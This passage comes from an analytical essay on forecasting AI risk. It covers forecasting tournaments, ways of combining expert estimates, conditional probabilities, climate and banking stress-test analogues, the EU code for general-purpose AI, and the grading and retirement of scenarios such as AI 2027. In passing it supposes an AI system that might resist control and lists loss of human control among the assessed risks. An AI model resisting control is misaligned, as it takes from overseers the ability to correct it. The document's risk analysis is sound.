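Only short-term forecasts can be checked so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions from 2022 whose answers are now known.

Both groups had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6 percent, and superforecasters 2.3 percent. Across this and three other tests of AI, the experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6 percent, and the superforecasters 9.7 percent. Both groups had overestimated progress in climate technology, such as hydrogen made with renewable electricity.

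The panel may be repeating the error. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected the best AI model at the end of 2026 to have a time horizon of 3.4 hours at 80 percent reliability. METR published a result of 3.1 hours while the survey was still open, more than seven months before the end of the year.

People who underestimate AI progress do not necessarily underestimate its danger. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between accuracy on the short-term questions and views about long-term risk. But the panel expects much more risk if progress is rapid, so anyone who underestimates the chance of rapid progress will probably underestimate the overall risk.

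Checking the accuracy of low probabilities takes a very large number of cases. A forecaster who gives 1 percent to each of 100 unrelated disasters expects one of them to happen. If 1 percent is right for each, there is a 37 percent chance that none will happen. If the true chance is 3 percent, that falls to about 5 percent. Seeing no disasters in 100 cases would therefore favour the lower figure, but nobody has 100 comparable AI catastrophes to forecast, so estimates of the risk of a single catastrophe by 2100 will never have such a track record.

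The tournament supports asking a group instead of one person, because the median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. But the median did not beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend. Such a rule does well when little changes, but it could not forecast a kind of event that has never occurred.

### Who gets asked?

People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to study its dangers, so a survey of AI risk specialists may overstate the risk. But specialists also know things that generalists do not, so leaving specialists out would create a different bias.

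The results cannot show which bias is larger. In the tournament, the specialists and the superforecasters were about equally accurate on the short-term questions, and each group kept its view of the long-term risk. The panel's experts may be less alarmed than many people who write AI scenarios. Their median date for artificial general intelligence, if it arrives this century, is 2050, whereas the AI Futures Project gives it roughly even odds of arriving by the end of 2027. The two definitions differ, and the panel's requires most panellists to agree that a commercial system meets it at a limited cost, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of two decades.

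It is better to report the two groups' estimates separately than to average them. The ordinary average of the sceptics' 0.12 percent and the concerned group's 20 percent is about 10 percent, while the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 1.5 percent. Statisticians use both, and *Global-Change Scenarios* notes that there is no generally accepted way to choose experts or combine their estimates. An official who learns only that "experts say 10 percent" would not know that there may be no expert who believes that figure.

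A narrow confidence interval can hide the same disagreement. Saeri and colleagues give a 95 percent interval of 16.9 to 26.4 percent for the mean estimate of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities. The interval shows how much the mean might change with a different sample of similar experts. It does not mean that most experts gave a figure in that range, or that the true risk lies within it.

### What will governments do?

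Grübler and Nakicenovic's objection about social choices applies strongly to AI. Forecasters on the panel disagreed about how governments would react, and some expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

Giving an extreme AI scenario a low probability could be misleading. For example, forecasters might give a 1 percent chance of catastrophe because they expect strict regulation, and a minister might then conclude that regulation is unnecessary. *Global-Change Scenarios* describes the same contradiction in climate policy, where officials could use scenarios that assume deep emissions cuts to argue against making those cuts. Forecasters can avoid this problem by giving the minister both the probability with regulation and the probability without it.

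Someone who cannot influence the policy should instead use the overall probability, which includes the chance that governments regulate well. A hospital deciding whether to keep paper records as a backup is in this position.

In the Delphi study, the experts' risk estimates depend strongly on the assumed policy. The first case, "business as usual", assumes that companies and governments continue what they already do without adding safeguards specific to AI. The second assumes practical, cost-effective safeguards. The experts' mean estimate of the probability of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities falls by nearly half from the first case to the second, and the estimate for risks from competition between developers falls from about 17 percent to 7 percent. Saeri and colleagues described the safeguards only briefly, and concede that different experts may have imagined different policies.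 The comparison suggests that the experts expect safeguards to help, but it doesn't show which ones a government should adopt.

### Ranges and conditions

These problems are reasons to avoid a single figure, but not all of them justify giving no figure. Engineers estimate the risk of rare accidents at nuclear power plants by combining the failure rates of individual parts. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) modifies this method for AI. Because nobody can break a modern AI model into parts with known failure rates, assessors instead choose a broad band for the likelihood, often a factor of ten wide, and record the evidence and assumptions behind it.

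A band from 1 to 10 percent is wide but still useful, because it rules out both a one-in-a-million chance and a near certainty. But choosing a band still requires judgement, so two assessors who agree on the evidence could put the same risk in neighbouring bands. Their estimates of expected harm would then differ by a factor of ten.

Conditional probabilities make it easier to see what people disagree about. The panel's figures for catastrophe by 2100 are 2 percent after slow progress and 10 percent after rapid progress. If these were the only two possible cases, someone who gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance should put the total risk at 2.8 percent, and someone who gives it a 50 percent chance should put it at 6 percent. These two people agree about how dangerous each case would be but disagree about how fast AI will improve, which they can check in a few years.

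Forecasters have begun to look for such checks. From May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried out "conditional trees", which link a long-term AI risk to earlier events that would change people's estimates of it. METR (2025) took a related approach, asking 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how much AI progress would accelerate and what would follow if certain hypothetical results occurred. The group was small, so the answers are more useful for finding disagreements than for settling them.

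Conditional questions are easy to misread. Early results from the panel came from asking panellists what share of the panel would later say that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. Someone who expects 30 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" has not given rapid progress a 30 percent chance. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after readers criticised how the results treated these answers, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

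An author can therefore leave the story without a probability and attach one to the outcome it illustrates. For a scenario in which AI kills a large part of humanity, the author could write, "In mid-2026 the median expert on one panel gave a 2 percent chance of a catastrophe this large by 2100 if AI progress was slow, and 10 percent if it was rapid." The date matters because opinions change. In a Forecasting Research Institute study, 264 experts and superforecasters answered the same question twice, nine months apart. Fifteen percent raised their estimate of AI's impact by more than one point on a ten-point scale, and 11 percent lowered it by more than one point.

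### Decisions without an agreed probability

For cases where nobody can defend even a broad range of probabilities, Lempert and colleagues proposed starting with the decision instead of the forecast. An analyst lists the available policies, tests each one against a large number of possible futures, and looks for the conditions in which it fails. The aim is to find a policy that works reasonably well in most of those futures and to produce a short list of the risks that remain.

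Probability comes in at the last step, as a threshold for deciding whether a safeguard is worth buying. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit and would reduce the harm in the extreme case from 100 units to 20. It would prevent 80 units of harm in that case, so on average it is worth buying if the chance of the extreme case is above 1 in 80, or 1.25 percent. People who put the chance at 2 percent and people who put it at 10 percent can agree to buy it, and only someone who puts it below 1.25 percent has a reason to object. If the safeguard cost 0.05 units, the threshold would fall to about 0.06 percent, and even someone who puts the chance at 0.1 percent should agree.

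This approach also shows when a better probability is not worth the effort. The IPCC describes a study of low water levels in the River Thames that included uncertainty about emissions, climate models and the river itself. Differences between climate models mattered most, so a water company there would have gained more from better climate models than from settling the argument about emissions.

Lempert and colleagues admit their method is in many respects more subjective than forecasting. The analyst chooses which futures and policies to test, and can miss the one that matters. They also think ordinary probabilities are probably more useful when scientists understand a problem well, or when there are few ways to hedge against several dangers at once. In the safeguard example, somebody still had to estimate that the harm would fall from 100 to 20. For an AI system that might resist control,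 that estimate could be as uncertain as the scenario's probability.

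## Which decisions need an extreme scenario?

Which scenario to use depends on the decision, even when people have a good estimate of each scenario's probability. An engineer designing a flood barrier has to consider water much higher than she expects, but an economist who treats that same flood as the normal case will overstate the benefits of preventing it.

### The case for studying extremes

People who face a risk usually want to know both what is likely and how bad it could get. In *Climate science needs to take risk assessment much more seriously*, Sutton (2019) argues that climate scientists have concentrated on what is likely. In 2013, for example, the IPCC called the collapse of a major system of Atlantic currents "very unlikely" this century, but its summary did not explain what a collapse would do. Sutton thinks that physical scientists wrongly left such questions to other fields,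 and that they may also have feared being accused of scaremongering.

The order of the questions matters too. In *Telling the boiling frog what he needs to know*, Sharpe (2019) imagines a frog in a slowly heating pot. If its adviser forecasts that the water will be about 2°C warmer in five minutes, the frog has no strong reason to jump out. If the frog instead asks first what the worst outcome is and then how likely that is, it learns that it could boil to death and that the chance is low but rising.

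In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) cite evidence that IPCC reports gave warming of at least 3°C less coverage than its likelihood warranted. They also show how the worst case can affect a decision. Spraying particles high into the atmosphere to reflect sunlight might improve the median outcome, but the planet would warm very fast if the spraying suddenly stopped. Comparing only the medians would miss that danger. They also mention the minimax rule, which ranks policies by their worst outcomes. The rule is useful when nobody knows the probabilities, but it can make the choice depend entirely on one very unlikely disaster.

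Energy modellers tend to avoid extremes for practical reasons. McCollum, Gambhir and colleagues point out in *Energy modellers should explore extremes more systematically in scenarios* (2020) that many models move in steps of five or ten years, so they cannot easily represent a sudden financial crisis. Modellers have also tried to make their models realistic, and people tend to judge realism by the present world.

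### Do extremes crowd out likelier harms?

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that scientists should study catastrophes, but thought extreme scenarios already got too much attention. RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 accounted for about half of the scenario mentions in recent IPCC reports on climate impacts. Burgess and colleagues worried that more emphasis on extremes would crowd out research on more plausible futures. They also warned that fear can lead to terrible policies. In the 1960s and 1970s, mistaken forecasts of catastrophic overpopulation contributed to forced sterilisation in several countries and to China's one-child policy.

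*Reply to Burgess et al* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), from the *Climate Endgame* team, argues that counting high-emissions scenarios is a poor way to measure research on catastrophe. A study of maize yields under SSP5-8.5, for example, may not examine whether failed harvests could lead to war. Even with moderate emissions, disaster could come from a strong climate response, severe impacts, fragile societies or people's reactions. If each of these four factors, and emissions, had an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total chance would be about 5 percent.

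Both sides are partly right. Climate researchers studied one extreme, very high emissions, much more than others. Focusing on one extreme can therefore draw attention away from other extremes as well as from more likely harms. The same could happen in AI if analysts concentrated on very fast progress and hardly studied how hospitals would cope if a model they all relied on stopped working.

Analysts choosing an extreme scenario also need to check whether it is possible. In RealClimate's *The best case for worst case scenarios* (2019), Schmidt rules out an imminent methane release large enough to seriously change the global climate, because too little methane is available and the Arctic has been warmer before without such a release. He writes that dismissing plausible worst cases makes them more likely, and that dwelling on impossible ones drains energy and focus.

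### A flood barrier and a cost-benefit estimate

Liebreich, a former board member of Transport for London, says in Cleaning Up's *RCP8.5 Is Dead, What Comes Next?* that if RCP8.5 were plausible, London would have to start buying land and paying for higher flood defences almost immediately. If it is not, the city can spend the money on something else. Pielke makes a similar argument about San Francisco's airport, which is barely above sea level, and says its planners should focus on more plausible scenarios.

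Unnecessary defences waste money, but a barrier that is too low can let the sea into a city, which is usually a much more expensive mistake than building one too high. Very high water could also occur under lower emissions than RCP8.5 assumes, if ice sheets melt faster than expected. The engineer should therefore start with the water level that would overwhelm the city and ask how likely it is from any cause.

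She can also divide the decision into parts. The city could reserve enough land now for a barrier against an extreme rise in sea level, build a smaller one for a more moderate rise, and enlarge it later if necessary. It should reserve the land early because the land will be hard to get back once people build houses on it.

A cost-benefit estimate needs an expected baseline rather than an extreme one, because it compares a policy's average gain with its cost. Suppose a programme costs $30 billion and would prevent a tenth of a country's flood damage. With an extreme baseline of $500 billion in damage, the programme appears to save $50 billion. With an expected baseline of $200 billion, it saves $20 billion, which is less than it costs. Measuring climate progress from RCP8.5 overstates that progress in the same way.

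Dropping the extreme case would bias the estimate the other way, so the economist should include it, weighted by its probability.

### The reasonable worst case

The UK government's National Risk Register gives emergency planners an extreme scenario for each of the main emergencies the country could face. Officials describe a "reasonable worst case", the worst plausible version of the emergency after discounting highly unlikely variations. They then score its impact and put its likelihood in one of five bands, from less than 0.2 percent to more than 25 percent. A local council can use the scenario to work out how many generators or emergency beds it might need.

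The register's 2023 edition listed AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that gradually damages the economy or national security, and did not include a reasonable worst case for it. In 2025 the government moved chronic risks to a separate analysis. Some AI emergencies would resemble scenarios the register already contained. If a cyberattack cuts off a hospital's electricity, the hospital needs the same generators whether a person or an AI system planned the attack. But AI could make the attack more likely, or allow someone to attack the electricity, water and telephone systems at once. A planner who considered each emergency separately might not prepare for a simultaneous attack.

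Planning for a single worst case can also leave a country prepared for the wrong disaster. In 2024 the UK's public inquiry into Covid-19 found that the government had relied too heavily on one scenario, an influenza pandemic, and recommended assessing a wider range. Emergency planners preparing for AI risks would similarly need several different kinds of severe scenario.

### How central banks test for severe losses

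Central banks use stress tests to check whether commercial banks have enough capital to absorb the losses from a severe event. For climate risks, many central banks use scenarios from the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors. Forvis Mazars' *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios* lists the Bank of England, the European Central Bank (ECB) and the Bank of Canada among the users.

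Some newer scenarios do not depend on what happens in 2100. OMFIF's *Assessing the immediate climate financial risks in NGFS’ short-term scenarios* (2025) describes a set that runs only to 2030 and uses extreme weather of a kind that has already occurred, sometimes with floods and droughts in the same year. Such a drought is known to be possible, although the combination may still be unlikely.

The ECB added climate risks to the adverse economic scenario from the EU's 2025 bank stress test and found that the banks most exposed to climate losses may not be the ones that looked weakest in the main test. A general crisis scenario can therefore miss weaknesses that a more specific one reveals.

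Central banks do not appear to have announced any changes to their stress tests in response to RCP8.5's retirement. The Daily Signal's *Wall Street's Dirty Secret*, an opinion piece, calls on regulators to retract every test based on RCP8.5 or SSP5-8.5, and on the ECB to correct its guidance to 112 banks that it tested against a "Hot House World" pathway. In the NGFS (2024) scenarios, however, "Hot House World" covers futures in which governments keep their current policies or only carry out their existing pledges, and does not mean RCP8.5.

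Regulators have good reason to check whether a stress test still includes RCP8.5, which could enter through the local data on floods or heat. Correcting an excessively severe test matters most for the banks that failed it, because they might have had to hold more capital than they needed. Banks that passed would probably pass a milder version too.

Carbon Tracker's *NGFS scenarios and the damage done* makes the opposite criticism, that the scenarios are too mild. They assume that damage grows with the square of the temperature rise, so 4°C of warming does four times as much damage as 2°C, with no sudden jump when the climate passes a tipping point. The NGFS itself tells users to consider tail risks that its scenarios may not capture (NGFS, 2025). In December 2025, *Nature* retracted the study behind the NGFS damage estimates, and the NGFS published a statement about the estimates the same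 day (NGFS, 2025). The problem was unrelated to RCP8.5, so a regulator who only replaced the emissions scenario would not have fixed it.

In 2026, the ECB tried another approach, a reverse stress test. According to the Luxembourg bankers' association ABBL, the ECB told 110 banks to assume that their main capital ratio had fallen by at least 3 percentage points, and asked them to work out what could have caused it. Many chose wars, energy disruptions or cyberattacks.

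This method avoids arguing over whether one official scenario is plausible, and it uses what each bank knows about its own weaknesses. A hospital could do the same for AI by asking what would have to fail for it to turn away patients for a week. But the people answering may leave out causes that would embarrass them, so an outsider should review their answers.

### What the EU's code asks of AI developers

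The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires developers of the most capable models to use scenarios when they assess severe risks. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

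For each severe risk it identifies, a company develops scenarios of how the harm could happen. It then uses these scenarios and evidence such as test results to model the risk in more detail and estimate the probability and severity of the harm. Before releasing the AI model, the company compares these estimates with risk levels it set in advance, leaving a safety margin, and decides whether the risk is acceptable.

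The code therefore neither treats a catastrophe as the expected outcome nor ignores it because it is unlikely. But it lets companies express an estimate as a numerical range, a combination such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or a single word such as "moderate". Two companies could use the same word for very different probabilities, and a single score may not show whether a risk is likely and mild or unlikely and disastrous. The code also lets companies decide how many scenarios are appropriate and how detailed they should be, so a regulator would need to check that companies had not left out the most severe ones.

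### From a model's abilities to a possible harm

The method that Wisakanto and colleagues adapted from nuclear engineering is more detailed than the code. They criticise current AI assessments for testing a few selected dangers and not recording many of their assumptions.

One method of assessing AI risk starts with lists of the system's abilities, knowledge and tools, and of the parts of society it could affect. Assessors use these lists to look for dangers they might otherwise overlook. They then trace the steps by which an ability could lead to harm, including how the harm could spread. Finally, they assign each risk a likelihood band and a severity band, and combine the results in a report card.

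For example, an assessor might worry that a model could gain unauthorised access to private information. She would list the possible routes of attack, then use test results to judge which ones the model can exploit. If the model gained a new tool, she could add the routes the tool opens without rewriting the whole assessment.

For a decision about a particular model, this approach works better than a story about AI in 2030. Its weakness is that an AI system can fail in a way nobody listed, and Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that no current method can guarantee safety.

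### Borrowing from terrorism insurance

Insurers already estimate losses from disasters that have never happened. In the United States, a federal programme that shares the cost of terrorism insurance sends them a "data call", a request to estimate their losses from a specified attack. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) quotes the 2024 version, which describes a car bomb that spreads radioactive material through Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. It specifies the street corner, wind direction and affected area. Insurers then estimate property damage, business interruption costs and claims from injured workers.

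The detail lets an insurer look up which buildings and employees it covers in the area. This part of the exercise requires only an estimate of the loss if the attack happens, not the probability of the attack.

Carpenter and colleagues propose something similar for AI, but with probabilities. One group would write detailed catastrophe scenarios, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate how likely and how costly they were. The groups would then repeat the process, each using what the other had learned. Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the two groups' work independent, which makes sense because people who spend months writing a frightening scenario may overestimate its likelihood.

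A basic insurance model adds up the losses from every catastrophe in a period. Suppose a kind of AI failure happens on average once every 50 years and costs insurers $20 billion each time. The average loss is $400 million a year, which is a useful starting point for setting premiums. But an insurer that covered the whole loss and kept only $400 million would go bankrupt when the failure happened. EU rules therefore require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a year so bad that they would expect it only once in 200 years.

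The proposal will probably work better for estimating losses than for estimating probabilities. If a data call described a fault that disabled a widely used AI model for five days, insurers could count the affected customers and estimate their claims. But they have no past AI catastrophes to use in calculating how often such failures would happen.

Carpenter and colleagues hope that the process will gradually uncover dangers nobody had imagined. They use the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of judging future risks only by past experience. Writing more scenarios should reduce this problem, but it cannot show how many dangers remain undiscovered.

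### Matching the scenario to the decision

The table suggests which scenarios to use for five decisions about AI. These suggestions are inferences from the climate, banking and insurance examples, not an established standard.

| Decision | Suitable scenario | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency planning | Several extremes that differ in kind | Services cannot train staff or build spare capacity once the emergency has begun |
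| Release of a model | A range that includes severe misuse and failure | Most of the benefits come from ordinary use, but the worst harm may come from rare events |
| Insurance capital | An extreme with a stated probability | An insurer has to survive a very bad year, not an average one |
| Labour policy | A central case with a range around it | Most spending should help workers in the likeliest conditions, and governments can adjust it as jobs change |
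| Research priorities | A range that includes neglected extremes | Studying only likely futures misses disasters, but one popular extreme can take up too much of the budget |

Decisions that are hard to reverse may call for more extreme scenarios. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off if people misuse it. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, other people can keep copies forever. The company should therefore consider severe scenarios more carefully before publishing the weights than before offering the model through its own website.

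One organisation may also need different scenarios for different parts of its work. A labour ministry could plan its retraining courses around the central case, since it can open or close courses every year. But it should check whether its computers and staff could pay all claimants on time if unemployment claims suddenly tripled.

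## When should an AI scenario be revised or retired?

Analysts who choose a scenario for a decision also have to decide how long to keep using it. RCP8.5 stayed in use for about 15 years, but many AI scenarios cover five years or less, so their authors may need to decide after a year whether to revise them by correcting some assumptions or retire them by formally withdrawing them from current use and giving reasons. The AI Futures Project and the UK Government Office for Science have both reviewed their scenarios in public.

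### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027 contains many specific numbers, so people can check it against events. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo checked its 2025 predictions and, for each measure, calculated how fast events had moved as a percentage of the pace in the scenario. They put the overall pace at about 65 percent and judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on track.

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
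|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, at the rate for the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date the leading company's value reached $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading US company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Some grades depended on errors the team had made in 2025. The graph published with AI 2027 showed the wrong curve for time horizons. At 80 percent reliability, horizons had grown at 66 percent of the pace on that graph, but 104 percent of the pace the team's model implied.

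The team had also overestimated how much AI was already speeding up the software side of AI research. When they published the story, METR had not yet released a trial in which programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. In a reply to readers, the AI Futures Project said that the speed-up in late 2025 was about what the team had assumed for early 2025. AI had progressed during the year, but from a lower starting point than the team had assumed. The team thought this arguably made the grade too harsh.

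The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped them into categories, which gave 58 to 66 percent. Taken individually, the 15 predictions have a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the categories because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which they consider less informative than what AI can do.

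The choice of pace changes the forecast by 11 months, even though the evidence is the same. The team later estimated the date of full coding automation by dividing the 1.75 years from April 2025 to the start of 2027 by the pace. A pace of 58 percent gives April 2028, and a pace of 84 percent gives about May 2027.

### A higher grade in August

In a note added to the February post, Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote that data up to July 2026 suggested a pace of about 75 percent. In August the AI Futures Project published a fuller regrade and put the pace at 70 to 90 percent.

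By then the team had more data, but it had also changed its method. It dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, where progress had been slow, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, where progress had mostly been on pace. These two changes probably push the result in opposite directions, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise from 65 percent was real. The team could have found out by also grading the new data with the old method.

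The August post also reports some clear misses. In the story, China merges its AI projects into a national effort in mid-2026, but the team had heard of no such merger and thought they probably would have if it had happened. The story's leading company has security good enough to stop organised criminals and disgruntled employees, whereas the team judged that OpenAI and Anthropic were not yet secure even against current AI agents.

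Their largest error was about how much the public thinks about AI. The survey they had chosen as a measure showed no increase, and they wondered whether they should have picked a better one. They may be right, since AI did seem more prominent than a year before. But authors who replace a measure after it contradicts their prediction should keep reporting the old result next to the new one.

### Forecasts that turned around

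While grading the story, the team moved its AGI forecasts later and then earlier. The AI Futures Project has published a dated record of its median forecasts up to January 2026.

| Date | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Forecasts at publication |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Corrections to the team's model; the trial in which AI slowed programmers |
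| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Slower progress than in AI 2027; a new forecasting model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons; more useful coding agents |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | METR's report on Anthropic |

The new forecasting model, released in December 2025, predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered the 80 percent time horizon he thought full automation would require from three years to one. His forecast therefore moved partly because of new data and partly because he changed how he interpreted them.

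A scenario can seem ready to retire shortly before new evidence supports it. By August, as a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI had moved from 2027 to 2028, which could have seemed a good reason to retire the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI had sped up progress 1.7 times, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even the team's most aggressive model forecast had given this less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November.

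The new estimate is also uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any overall pace from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At 1.3 times, AI would contribute a speed-up of only about 1.2 times, and the five-month lead could disappear.

The team's other indicators are mixed. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote that a central path at AI 2027's speed would bring the 80 percent time horizon to about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR's November figure of 27 hours is for 50 percent reliability, so the 80 percent horizon must be shorter, which puts it at less than a quarter of the 120 hours. But revenue is well ahead of the scenario. According to Todd, AI 2027 had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

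Other forecasters reacted to METR's report. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took it as a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner, and a moderate reason to expect progress to accelerate afterwards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, collected several similar changes of mind but noted many sceptics. The forecasters' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they were all responding to the same partly redacted report.

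### The mild end of a range can expire too

The UK Government Office for Science replaced its scenarios in June 2026, only 14 months after publishing them. It had written them in 2023, so they were already more than a year old when published.

Much had changed since then. The Government Office for Science reports that the largest technology companies more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025, and that ChatGPT's weekly users grew from about 200 million in mid-2024 to 800 million in late 2025. Chatbots had become agents that could carry out long tasks, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had challenged America's lead in AI.

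In Annex C of the new document, the Office lists what it changed. The scores run from 1 to 5.

| 2023 scenario | 2026 scenario | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | More progress from putting existing AI to new uses; adoption lowered from 2 to 1 |
| AI Wild West | Open Frontier | Capability lowered from 3 to 1; more attention to opportunities |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Augmented Growth | A new scenario; the old one became part of Take-Off |
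| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption raised from 3 to 5 |
| AI on a Knife Edge | Take-Off | Safety lowered from 4 to 1; cooperation lowered from 2 to 1 |

For anyone choosing a range of scenarios, the most important change is at the low end. The Office now thinks AI is unlikely to "conclusively disappoint", and even the lowest capability score means AI substantially more capable than 2026 systems. In Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code by 2030 and outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity. Someone could still have written a low case in 2023 in which AI got no better, but events had ruled it out by 2026, just as they ruled out the old climate scenarios in which emissions fell quickly after 2020.

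People may be slow to notice that a mild case is out of date, because it alarms nobody and can seem cautious. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median answer was that AI would not solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems. A university that had used the survey's median as its slow case would have planned for this milestone to come nearly three decades later than it did.

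The Office may also have set its new minimum too high. In both of its slow scenarios, progress slows only after 2028. If a war or a financial crisis stopped progress in 2027, AI in 2030 could be less capable than in any of the Office's scenarios. An official whose policy depends on continued progress should therefore also test that policy against an earlier halt.

### When one result is not enough

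A scenario's probability can fall sharply and recover soon after. Suppose an analyst gives a fast scenario a 20 percent chance and a slower one 80 percent, so the odds are 1 to 4. Then a disappointing year for AI produces evidence that is three times as likely under the slower scenario. The odds become 1 to 12, and the fast scenario's probability falls to about 8 percent.

In the second year, something unexpected happens that is four times more likely under the fast scenario. The odds become 4 to 12, or 1 to 3, and the probability rises to 25 percent, higher than at the start. A rule that retired every scenario below 10 percent would have dropped this one after the first year, and analysts might then never have compared the second year's evidence with it.

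Lowering the threshold to 1 percent would help. Starting from odds of 1 to 4, it would take three results like the first one to fall below that threshold (1 to 108, or 0.9 percent). The results would have to be independent, because poor scores by one model on three benchmarks may provide little more evidence than a single poor score.

Another option is to retire a scenario only if it stays below the threshold at two reviews in a row. In the example, this rule would have kept the fast scenario. If the second year had been as disappointing as the first, the scenario's probability would have fallen to 2.7 percent and the analyst would have retired it after one extra year.

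Whether that delay matters depends on how the scenario is used. A ministry that bases its whole budget on a fast scenario should stop doing so as soon as the scenario is no longer a sensible central case. But the safeguard in the earlier example was worth buying at any probability above 1.25 percent, so the same scenario would still be useful as a stress test if its probability were 8 percent, or even 2.7 percent.

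Real forecasts can change just as much. In August 2025 Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028. In 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised the estimated chance of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15 percent to just under 30 percent, and described such guesses as unstable. Even a fairly low threshold can exclude a scenario too early. A 5 percent rule applied in November to the AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecast would have excluded the rate of progress that METR estimated less than three months later.

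### Rules for reviewing a scenario

The following rules are inferences from these cases and from the history of RCP8.5. They apply to mild scenarios as much as to extreme ones.

An author should set review dates in advance and name the signs to look for. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project planned quarterly updates, but the next one slipped to mid-August because of other work. The one after that came early because of METR's report, and the project warned that it had written this update quickly and might have made modelling errors. A fixed date makes it harder to ignore a scenario that is going wrong, but a major surprise may justify an extra review. The next regular review can then check whether the reaction to the surprise was excessive.

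The signs should concern what distinguishes the scenario from its rivals. For RCP8.5, coal use was a better sign than total emissions up to 2020. In a comment on the April update, Kokotajlo named three signs for AI: a clear acceleration in the time-horizon trend, good studies of how much AI speeds up programmers, and revenue from AI coding that approaches the income of all software engineers. The first two seem more useful, because revenue can rise when companies try out products they may not keep, and competition can hold it down while AI improves.

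Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives an example of a sign with a deadline. It translates Anthropic's broad prediction into observable events and forecasts that the prediction will be clearly false by mid-2027. It adds that a verdict could take longer if the company keeps its most powerful AI to itself. A scenario's author should therefore allow for "cannot tell yet" as a result. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected that it would still be hard at the end of 2026 to be confident about whether AI would begin to improve very rapidly in 2027.

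Each review should cover the slowest and mildest scenarios as well as the fastest and most harmful. Someone who checks only the high end will tend to lower it whenever AI progress or harm falls short of expectations, while leaving outdated low scenarios in place. The range then becomes too mild, even if each decision seemed reasonable.

The author should also say whether the world changed or the scenario was wrong from the start. ScenarioMIP named three trends when it dropped the emissions of SSP5-8.5, but people still argued about whether those emissions had ever been plausible. Annex C is more helpful because it gives separate reasons for each scenario. The Office corrected a flaw in the old Transformation Economy scenario by raising adoption, because AI could not displace so many workers unless more companies used it. It added Augmented Growth partly to balance the risks and opportunities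 that officials consider, which does not mean that a good outcome had become more likely.

Before retiring a scenario, its author should find out who depends on it. British officials have used the 2023 scenarios to test policies across government. Annex C shows that Open Frontier is the closest replacement for AI Wild West. But AI progress slows in the new scenario, so the results of policy tests against the old one may no longer hold. Nobody could list every user of a scenario as popular as RCP8.5, but a version number that users quote in their reports would let others find the work that needs checking.

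Finally, there should be a way to restore a retired scenario. The author can keep its text and data available, say what evidence would justify restoring it, and name someone to watch for that evidence. For a scenario of fast AI progress, the condition might be two independent measurements showing that AI research has sped up by at least half. Requiring only one would allow the scenario to be restored sooner, but it could then go in and out of use with every surprising report.

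### Keeping an old version for comparison

Frequent revision makes a scenario more accurate but harder to compare with earlier work, which is partly why climate modellers kept the same top level of forcing for years.

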